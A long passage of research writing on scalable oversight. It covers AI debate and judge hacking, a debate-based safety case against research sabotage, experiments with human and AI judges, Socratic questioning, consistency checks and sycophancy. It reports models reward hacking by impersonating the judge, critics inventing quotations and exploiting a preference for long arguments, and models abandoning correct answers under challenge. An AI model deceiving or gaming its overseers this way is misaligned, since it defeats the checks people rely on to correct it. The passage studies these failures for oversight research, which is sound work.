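If one judgement settles a whole debate, an error in that judgement has serious consequences. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied 12 debates about logic puzzles in which a language model judge had chosen the wrong answer. They traced 11 of these failures to the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

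A judge's random errors are easier to deal with because several judges or repeated debates can average them out. Systematic errors are more dangerous. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) as showing that such errors could let a dishonest debater win. Researchers call exploiting a judge's biases "judge hacking".

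A judge who always gets the same ten of 1,000 kinds of step wrong is still right 99% of the time on a random sample of steps. But a system that has learned which kinds she gets wrong can build an argument whose only false step is one she will accept. The critic finds that step and leads her to it in ten rounds of halving the argument, yet she rules for the false claim every time. A better critic would not help, because this one already found the false step. This explains why, in Carro and colleagues' account, Voudouris and his co-authors want judges to withstand the worst claims an adversary could steer them towards, which a high average score does not establish.

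Irving and colleagues worried about ordinary weaknesses in judges, such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A critic's refutation may depend on a true premise that the judge rejects. They suggest training judges, selecting better ones or restricting debate to questions that people judge well. Debate may also not help at all if the judge's ability is below some level, an idea that Shah and colleagues credit to Irving and Askell.

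Juries are another possible remedy. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But judges who share a blind spot offer no more protection against it than one judge.

### A safety case built on debate

A developer relying on debate would have to defend the judge's reliability as part of a wider argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. This one rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, doing well at debate means that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting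 can tolerate some errors.

The second claim holds only if the judge is right often enough for honesty to be the winning strategy, and if the debaters cannot find and exploit her remaining errors. Researchers can test the first condition on questions with known answers. The second condition is much harder to establish, because a test covers only a sample of the possible questions, while training rewards the debaters for finding the ones she gets wrong. *Can we trust the judge?* reports that Buhl and colleagues suggest holding one system fixed while training the other against it, to uncover flaws that a human judge might miss. Because of the fourth claim, the case would not justify using the agent where a single lie could do irreparable harm.

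*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use the safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to use it to justify a system they have already developed. For debate, following the engineers' practice would mean studying the judges' weak points before training begins.

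### What the person still has to do and understand

In a debate, the rival systems do most of the searching and testing, but the judge must still rule correctly on the final step. She may also have to recognise that a question is too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues propose that she reward a system for admitting ignorance, as long as it can defend that admission against its opponent.

The judge may not be the person who relies on the answer. The debates take place during training, and Irving and colleagues expect a model that predicts human rulings to decide most of them. The trained system can then answer questions without a debate. Unless someone runs a debate on her question, the user relies on other people's rulings on other questions, much as she would rely on a track record.

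Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may understand little of the subject. In one example from Irving and colleagues, two systems argue over a proof in a branch of mathematics that she has never studied. Both agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, but one denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can see the mistake without knowing what a functor is. Similarly, a novice can judge a disputed Go move by watching two strong programs play on from it and counting the score, but she won't learn from the score why the move was good. Irving and colleagues are less sure that this approach works when an argument uses concepts in ways that nobody can formalise.

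What the judge learns also depends on who wins. If she rejects an argument, she has seen the false step and can say why the argument fails, though its conclusion may still be true for another reason. If she accepts an argument, she has only seen an objection fail. If the system in the prime-number debate had correctly claimed 172 primes, she would have checked one number and taken the other 1,023 on trust. That falls short of the full human understanding that Bowman wants behind every answer. Her confidence in the numbers she didn't check depends on the critic having looked for an error and being able to recognise one.

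## Experiments on debate with human and AI judges

Irving, Christiano and Amodei left it to experiments to establish whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Researchers have since staged debates about stories, science, code and mathematics. The results depend heavily on which advantages the debaters have over the judge.

### Debates about a hidden text

In an early test of debate, two AI models saw an image of a digit and argued about which digit it was, taking turns to reveal pixels to a weaker model that judged the debate and saw only those pixels. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that the judge was right 89% of the time after six rounds, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels.

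Later studies used short stories. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and a judge who has not. The debaters can support their answers with certified quotations. The judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early studies from 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help human judges. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models optimised to be persuasive debate each other. According to Quanta Magazine, AI judges who could not read the story being debated chose the right answer 76% of the time after these debates and 54% of the time without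 them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the gain therefore comes from having someone find the relevant lines, which is still useful to an overseer with no time to read. A rival can also quote what the other side leaves out, whereas a single system controls everything the judge sees. But a dishonest debater can still quote something true but irrelevant, and a judge who confirms the quotation may then trust the rest of the case.

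### The trouble with consultancy

Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can usually question it. The researchers assign the wrong answer half the time. Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for training on human approval, which can reward a system for defending a wrong answer well.

This design makes consultancy easy to beat. Suppose a system would be right 80% of the time if it chose its own answers. A judge who simply believed it would score 80% in that case, but only 50% in consultancy. A debate that raised her score to 65% would beat consultancy and still leave her worse off than if she had deferred to the system's own choice. Consultancy shows what happens when a system argues equally hard for truth and falsehood, which matters if the system may be deceptive, but not whether debate is better than trusting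 a system with a good record.

Researchers can compare debate more fairly with a judge answering alone or with open consultancy, in which the system chooses the answer it defends. The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind included the comparison with judges answering alone. Quanta Magazine reported that debate "always led to more accuracy" in that study. But according to Carro and colleagues, when the debaters had no text hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently beat judges answering alone, and it could make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model. The magazine's claim fits the comparison with consultancy better.

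### A critic that knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues hid no information from the judge. One model solved a problem, a copy of it acted as critic and stated whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account of the same project, adds competition mathematics.

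The table gives their macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. A judge who accepted every solution in the Opus pairing would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

| Problems | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Solution defended by its author | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
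| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

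Elasky and colleagues count five successes for debate over open consultancy: both puzzle pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and on mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. But in the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did just as well with the solution alone. The author's defence of the solution lowered the judge's score in all three mathematics pairings, and with gpt-oss the critic only made up for that loss. The gain on code also depends partly on the wording of the instructions, since it fell from 14 points to about 7 when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

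Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped with code and puzzles only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairings, judges did some checking of their own in at least 78% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, apparently because it treated the critic's opinion as a reason to stop checking.

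Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap arises because critics tend to fail on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judges largely rubber-stamp the critic. If so, debate makes the judge about as accurate as the critic, and someone still has to establish that the critic is reliable.

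Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful code and puzzle pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. In theory, the exchange of rebuttals narrows a long argument down to a step the judge can check. A commenter on the updated account objected that the method was a grader with extra scaffolding, not adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree and nobody had trained it to win, so the results support getting a competent second opinion more than adversarial debate.

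### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. One debate was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only dropped its research into them.

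Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers asked beforehand about a broader belief, such as whether humans had ever built supersonic aircraft, and kept the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal. They analysed 507 human judgments, divided among several conditions.

In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 people were right before reading the debate and 53 were right afterwards, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger rise than after a debate.

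Chance could explain part of the contrast. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. In a simple test, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two final scores about 25% of the time. The difference between the groups' changes in score is harder to attribute to luck, with a probability of about 3% before any correction for multiple tests. The final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is also modest, since coin tosses would match or beat it about 9% of the time.

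Two more groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others, and including them gives a better estimate. Of the 324 people in all three groups, 157 were right before reading (48.5%) and 190 afterwards (58.6%). This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. On these questions, debate probably raises accuracy by about ten percentage points, but people are still wrong about two times in five.

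The remaining errors were concentrated among people who started with the false general belief. In the main condition, debate raised their accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. Accuracy among people whose general belief was true rose from 62% to 70%. The answer key may also contain mistakes, because the researchers wrote the statements and no specialist verified them. One statement they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, is disputable.

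Rahman and colleagues (2025) had run a similar study on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people are likely to hold firmer views. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in that study gained less from debate but also started from a higher level.

Judges tended to be correct more often when they were highly confident after a debate. Across a larger pool of judgments, 61.3% were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. An overseer who can tolerate one error in four could act on those judgments and send the rest elsewhere.

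### AI judges on the same questions

The study's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate while weaker AI models do not, which refers to the change in accuracy, not its level. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash was already 92.9% accurate before it read anything. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was still far more accurate than the people. These models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate. That explanation fits the small open model Gemma-3-4B less well, because debate lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%.

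To create more errors to correct, Carro and colleagues told the models to judge from the point of view of someone with a true or false general belief. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers told the model both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough, so it may have been following instructions instead of weighing evidence.

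Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and Gemma may be too weak to follow it. But people presumably have the widest gap and still benefited, so testing the idea would take an experiment that varies the gap directly.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read the same debate separately, forming 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest human result in the study.

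The improvement over single judges is about what majority voting should produce. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 62.8% of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each person is usually wrong. In groups where at least two members had started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate. The researchers assembled the groups afterwards from existing answers, so the result has yet to be confirmed with people recruited as a jury.

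Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes, accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Dewatripont and Tirole's model gives another reason to prefer separate votes, because each voter keeps some responsibility for the judgment.

Experiments with AI juries showed why discussion can reduce accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority 5% of the time. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without it, judges who were alone in being right changed their answer more often than judges who were alone in being wrong. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models. Each judge in the mixed panels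 also had a different demographic persona, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

### Training through debate

Debate was originally meant for training AI systems, which puts much more pressure on the judge than a one-off test. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on questions about stories the judge could not see.

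Kenton and colleagues moved to mathematics, where the judge sees everything. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition problems and used the weaker Flash Lite as the judge, which they did not train. In the ordinary set-up, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded according to how many of the judge's eight votes accepted it. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded according to the remaining votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not for training.

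Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. It wrote comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions included them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The model's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

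These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, which exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

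When the researchers weakened the judge further, by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made both the verdicts and the solutions more accurate. Rebuttals had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but their critics were not rewarded for lying. Letting the solver reply seems to matter once training rewards the critic for misleading the judge.

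In another test, Kenton and colleagues gave a critic the correct verdicts during training. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but it made slow progress when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth. The judge in these debates ruled on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so even if the critic exposed a bad step, the answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. Debate then saves the judge much less work than the theory predicts.

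Other training results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the hacking got worse. They point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating many responses and keeping the most successful. They found that adding a critic raised accuracy but that optimising the critic as well contributed little. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

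Training can evidently improve a system's answers even while the critic misleads the judge, but this improvement does not by itself make the answers easier for a user to check.

### Which gaps, and how much understanding

Irving described the difficulty to Quanta Magazine by asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" The evidence for debate is strongest when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Debate helps people judge unfamiliar facts somewhat more accurately, and it helps AI judges more when debaters can show them genuine quotations from a text the judges have not read.

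The evidence on gaps in reasoning comes mostly from AI judges working on code, puzzles and mathematics. Debate helps some of them, provided that the critic is more capable than the judge and the judge can check what the critic points out. A computer can verify the answers to all of these problems, so it is unclear whether debate also helps with research plans or value judgments, where it is most needed. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognise in those areas.

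None of these experiments tests whether a judge can evaluate a debate that depends on concepts the judge lacks. The human judges chose between short statements in ordinary language. The AI judges used by Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. came from the same model families as the debaters, so they probably shared most of the debaters' concepts and some of their blind spots.

Nearly all the studies score verdicts, and a judge can reach a correct verdict by believing the right debater. One condition in Carro and colleagues' study came closer to testing understanding by asking 89 people, after a debate on one question, a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the supersonic ban was asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight, which they could work out if they had learned that supersonic aircraft carried paying passengers.

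After the debate, 52 of the 89 (58.4%) were right, compared with 50.6% on the original questions before the debate. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because the final score is almost the same as in the main debate condition. But after correction for multiple tests, the comparison with guessing gives p = 1.0, and the true difference between the two conditions could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The sample is too small to tell whether the readers had learned something about supersonic flight or had only picked a winner in the debate.

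## Socratic questioning, by the overseer and by the system

An overseer without a rival system to search for flaws can still question the system herself, though people in Carro and colleagues' study who questioned a consultant became more confident but no more accurate. Such questioning is often called Socratic, after the Athenian philosopher who exposed self-assured experts by asking them simple questions. The word also describes teaching by asking questions until the pupil works out the answer. When the overseer asks the questions, she chooses what to examine and hopes to catch the system in a contradiction. If the system questions her instead, it makes that choice and she has to do the reasoning.

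### Testing a doctor without knowing medicine

Plato's *Charmides* (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation) contains an early argument against questioning by the overseer. Socrates and Critias are discussing a "science of science", a general ability to tell knowledge from ignorance. Socrates argues that someone with only this ability could not tell a doctor from an impostor. A doctor's knowledge concerns health and disease, so an examiner has to ask him about those, and only another doctor can judge whether what he says is true and what he does is right.

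Like the examiner, an overseer who questions a system about proteins or contract law can easily think of questions but cannot tell whether the answers are right. Still, a layperson can see whether patients recover, just as Goldman's novice can see whether a predicted eclipse takes place, and she may notice when an impostor contradicts himself. The argument therefore goes too far if it means that the overseer can learn nothing.

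Socrates then allows that the general ability may have a more modest use, which is to help someone who already knows a subject examine other people on it better. On this view, skill in questioning adds to knowledge of the subject but does not replace it, so a company that wants people to question a legal AI system would do better to train lawyers in questioning than to hire skilled interrogators who know no law.

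### What a contradiction proves

Socrates can use his method, the elenchus, without knowing the subject. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* describes it, someone states a thesis that he claims to know. Socrates asks him to clarify it and to give his opinions on related matters, then argues that these opinions contradict the thesis. He concludes that the person did not know what he was talking about, since real knowledge would have kept him from contradicting himself.

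Socrates' method of refutation, the elenchus, does not establish that the speaker's thesis is false. Gregory Vlastos, a scholar of ancient philosophy, made this problem famous in a 1983 article. Socrates often claims to have refuted the thesis itself, but he has shown only that it conflicts with other statements the speaker accepted, and the speaker could give up one of those instead. Donald Davidson makes the same point in *Plato's Philosopher*, published in the London Review of Books, where he says that the elenchus logically shows only that a set of propositions is inconsistent.

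How strongly a contradiction counts against a thesis depends on what the questioner knows about the other statements. Suppose a system tells an overseer that a customer can leave a contract at any time without cost. When questioned, it adds that clause 40 requires ninety days' notice and that fees continue during the notice period. The three statements cannot all be true. Before she noticed the conflict, the overseer was 90% sure of the first statement, 99% sure of the second, because she had read clause 40 herself, and 70% sure of the third. If these judgements were independent, the contradiction raises the chance that the first statement is false from 10% to only 27%, and the chance that the third is false from 30% to 80%. Had she also looked up the rule on fees and been 99% sure of it, the chance that the first statement is false would have risen to 85%. A refutation is therefore strong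 only if she has independent grounds for the statements she uses in it, which is again the difficulty in the *Charmides*.

It may also be natural to resolve a contradiction without entirely giving up any of the statements. Jäger and Malfatti (2020), in *The social fabric of understanding*, observe that it is often unclear how to resolve a contradiction, and that the answer may be to narrow the range of cases the conflicting claims cover. For example, perhaps customers can leave without cost in the first month but must give notice afterwards.

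According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), Vlastos thought Socrates could go further because he also believed certain things about his method. One was that anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that contradict it. Another was that his own beliefs, after years of such testing, were consistent. If both are right, Socrates had no false moral beliefs, because any false one would contradict his other beliefs.

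The first assumption is doubtful for people and even more doubtful for AI systems. If a system makes a false claim about a contract but still reports each clause correctly when asked, patient questioning can expose the error. But a system that learned a misconception from many sources may also have learned the other claims that fit with it. The imitator in the example of the diamond and the vault, which reports whatever a person watching the video would believe, might never contradict itself.

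### Consistency checks

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr turned this kind of questioning into a test for systems whose answers nobody can grade. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), they asked models sets of questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, whatever the right answers are. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse over the years, though a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record. In each example, a person can see that something is wrong without being able to evaluate the position, forecast the record or decide on bail.

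Such a conflict can also show the minimum size of a system's error. Suppose a system gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. At most one can win, so their true chances add up to no more than 100%, and at least one forecast must be at least 10 points too high. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would add up to 100% and could still be badly wrong, so consistency checks can't show the maximum size of the error.

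Paleka and other colleagues turned the election example into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They imagine a trader who bets against the system at its own odds. If the system would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first candidate wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second, the trader can sell it both. He collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. The more the trader could earn, the less consistent the forecasts are. Forecasters that did better on such scores also tended to be more accurate. The score can therefore help compare systems before the outcomes are known, but it does not show that any particular forecast is right. It might also become less useful if developers trained systems to do well on it. A forecaster could, for example, answer 50% to every yes-or-no question and never contradict itself about whether an event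 will or will not happen.

The limits are clearer in the earlier example of a system that gets 20 of 400 questions wrong. Suppose 15 of those errors are settled misconceptions, which the system repeats however the overseer words the question. The other five wrong answers change when she rewords the question, and so do 10 of the correct ones. She can then find 15 unstable answers, a third of which are wrong. Among the 385 stable answers, the error rate is 3.9%, barely lower than the original 5%. To find the other 15 errors, she would have to ask different questions that bear on the same facts, which requires knowing how the facts are connected.

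Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021), in *Interrogating the Black Box*, made this requirement explicit. In their framework, a program called the investigator questions a learning system, the suspect, to find out whether it follows a stated policy. Their example is a film recommender. When someone looks up an independent action film directed by a woman, the recommender must suggest films from at least ten genres, even though it has little data on such films. The investigator looks for pairs of similar films where one gets a varied list and the other doesn't. The framework treats the two results as arguments that attack each other, so the conflict stays visible even when the average is high. Somebody must first define "similar", and for films the researchers suggest comparing keywords.

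Consistency checks fail when the overseer lacks the concepts to judge which cases are alike. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise two equivalent positions, and anyone who knows what a record is can see that it can't get worse. But an overseer who doesn't know what makes proteins alike can't tell which two should behave in the same way. She may see a contradiction where the system has correctly treated different cases differently, or miss a real one. If she asks the system which cases are alike, she is relying on it to design its own test.

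### Giving way under challenge

Socratic questioning works only if the person answering says what they believe. In Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates tells a boy to "always answer just what you think". A language model might fail to do this when a user challenges it, because training on human approval can teach it to treat the user's doubt as a sign that its answer was wrong.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) asked six models to judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A scripted user then disagreed with every answer, right or wrong. All six models gave up some correct answers. They also changed some answers when the user only asked whether they were sure.

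The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. On average, the models changed from right to wrong on 19.4% of the reviews and from wrong to right on 6.1%. That should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the paper reports a drop of 6.3. Unless the models' first answers were much more accurate here than in the separate run used as a baseline, at least one of these figures is wrong. A reader can find this conflict without knowing anything about language models, but she can't tell from it which figure to correct.

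The six models were also several generations old by late 2026, and the task was close to guesswork, since they were right only about 60% of the time before anyone challenged them. It can be reasonable for such an unreliable judge to give way, and the models could not know that the disagreement was automatic. The experiment shows a failure that overseers should look for, but it is weak evidence of how often current models would give way on questions they can answer well.

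The failure matters to an overseer even if it is fairly rare. Suppose she challenges all 400 answers in the earlier example, and the system changes 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It corrects 12 errors but abandons 38 correct answers, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. She would do better to keep the original answers and treat each change, like her own disagreement, as a reason to check more closely. The 50 answers that the system changed include 12 of its 20 errors.

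The overseer can also question the system without revealing her doubts. If she asks related questions in separate conversations, the system has no access to its earlier answers, so it can't adjust new answers to fit them or back away from them. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination of a saved copy uses the same idea. When two answers conflict, she can show the system both without saying which she prefers or, better, settle the matter with evidence other than the system's opinion.

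### A lesson in doubling a square

The boy in the *Meno* is an enslaved member of Meno's household who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy is certain they would be twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it contains four of the original squares, so its area is 16 square feet instead of eight. Socrates then gets him to agree that the right length is between two feet and four. The boy suggests three, counts nine square feet, and admits that he doesn't know.

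Socrates compares the effect to a shock from a torpedo fish, and tells Meno that it has done the boy good. The boy would earlier have repeated his mistake to any audience, but now he wants to find the answer. Jäger and Malfatti call his earlier condition an "illusion of balance", in which someone thinks her beliefs fit together when they do not. If a system's questions freed an overseer from such an illusion, she would gain something even if the conversation ended there, because she would no longer rely on a mistaken belief when approving outputs.

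Socrates then draws four of the original squares together, with a diagonal across each. The four diagonals enclose a tilted square. The boy sees that each diagonal cuts its square in half, so the tilted square consists of four halves of two square feet each, or eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates claims that he taught the boy nothing and that the boy had the answer in him all along. An old objection is that Socrates knew the answer, drew the crucial line himself and asked questions to which the boy mostly had to say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* accepts that the questions are leading and that Socrates eventually presents the answer as a question. It replies that the boy still works through the reasoning and sees how the answer follows from what he already believed.

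The reply holds for checking the answer but not for finding it. The boy proposed four feet and then three feet, both wrong, but he could confirm each step towards the diagonal by counting squares and halves. An overseer who has to accept or reject an answer needs the ability to check it more than the ability to find it, so a leading question can still be useful to her.

But a system can also mislead her with questions. The boy's second mistake followed a true hint, that the side was longer than two feet and shorter than four. If Socrates had believed three was correct and stopped there, the boy would have reached a false answer that he thought was his own. The counting protected him because its result did not depend on what Socrates believed. An overseer needs a similar check at each step. Without one, the feeling of having worked something out for herself could make her overconfident.

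Questions also make it harder to hold the system to a position. If the system says that a clause is harmless, the overseer can record the statement and check it later. If it instead asks, "Doesn't another clause already cover that danger?", it may influence her just as much without claiming anything. She can limit this problem by having the system write down its own answer before the questions start and reading that answer only after they end.

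Socrates does not yet count the boy's correct answer as knowledge. He says the boy's new opinions are "like a dream" and would become exact understanding only if someone asked him the same things repeatedly and in different forms. Such questioning is a sensible test for an overseer too. If she has understood the lesson, she should be able to double a square of a different size without help.

### Authorities who ask and authorities who tell

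Modern philosophers have used Socrates as a model of an authority who does more than supply correct beliefs. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2015) contrasts this "Socratic" approach with a "Hobbesian" one, which Jäger attributes to Zagzebski. On the Hobbesian approach, presumably named after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted citizens to submit their judgement to a sovereign, a person adopts the authority's belief and lets it replace her own reasons. On the Socratic approach, the authority also helps her see how strongly her own reasons count for and against the belief, so that she understands the subject better.

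Suppose an overseer distrusts a contract because it has no penalty for late delivery. A Hobbesian authority would tell her the contract is safe, and she would set her worry aside. A Socratic one might ask what happens to the payment if the goods are late. If she then finds a clause that lets the buyer withhold payment, she keeps her concern about late delivery but sees why it is less serious than she thought. She also knows what would make it serious again, such as an amendment removing the clause.

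In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, Croce thinks that Jäger has described a special case. He distinguishes the abilities that help an expert solve new problems in her field from those that help her meet a novice's needs. The second group includes noticing what the novice wants to know and understanding what he can follow. The hardest of these abilities is maieutic ability, the ability to guide him to an answer by questions alone. Croce's fictional Professor Ivory Tower is an expert in quantum mechanics but shares her work with nobody, so she is not an authority for anyone. A student who has taken one course on Baltic literature, however, can be an authority for someone who knows nothing about it.

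Most benchmarks for AI systems measure abilities of the first kind. A system that predicts protein structures could be an excellent Professor Ivory Tower, but a chatbot that worked out what a particular overseer had misunderstood could help her more, even if it discovered nothing new. Training a system to solve harder problems does not necessarily make it better at helping a novice, as the trade-off between accuracy and legibility in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment also suggests.

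In one of Croce's examples, a child believes that boats float because fish hold them up. His grandmother asks how many fish are under a large yacht, and he says there must be hundreds. She asks why no fishermen are trying to catch them. He is now unsure, so she asks whether fish hold him up when he lies in the water. He answers that there are no fish around him when he swims, and concludes that the water makes him float. The child changes his mind because of things he can judge for himself. Croce points out that he doesn't have to defer to his grandmother, or even believe that she knows more than he does.

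This is an attractive feature for oversight because it spares the overseer part of the work of establishing that a system deserves her trust. She still depends on the system's choice of questions, just as the child depends on his grandmother's, even though he judges each answer himself. An overseer led through ten well-chosen questions about a contract might judge every answer correctly and never look at the clause that matters. She would need a second critic or questions of her own to guard against that omission.

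Croce also defends authorities who simply explain. If a child has a fanciful theory of how fish breathe, his grandmother can tell him a better one and he will understand it at once. Following the philosopher Kenneth Boyd, Croce calls this easy understanding, which a listener with enough background can gain just by making sense of what someone says. Jäger's definition would deny the grandmother authority unless she also had maieutic ability, which seems too strict. A system would also waste an overseer's time by asking twenty questions about something it could explain in two sentences.

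### Questions in place of explanations

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether questions from an AI system help people reason better than explanations do. They asked 204 participants to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some participants had no help, some read the system's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and others saw the same kind of information as a question. If a statement drew a general conclusion from one person's experience, the system might explain that one case is not enough or ask whether it is.

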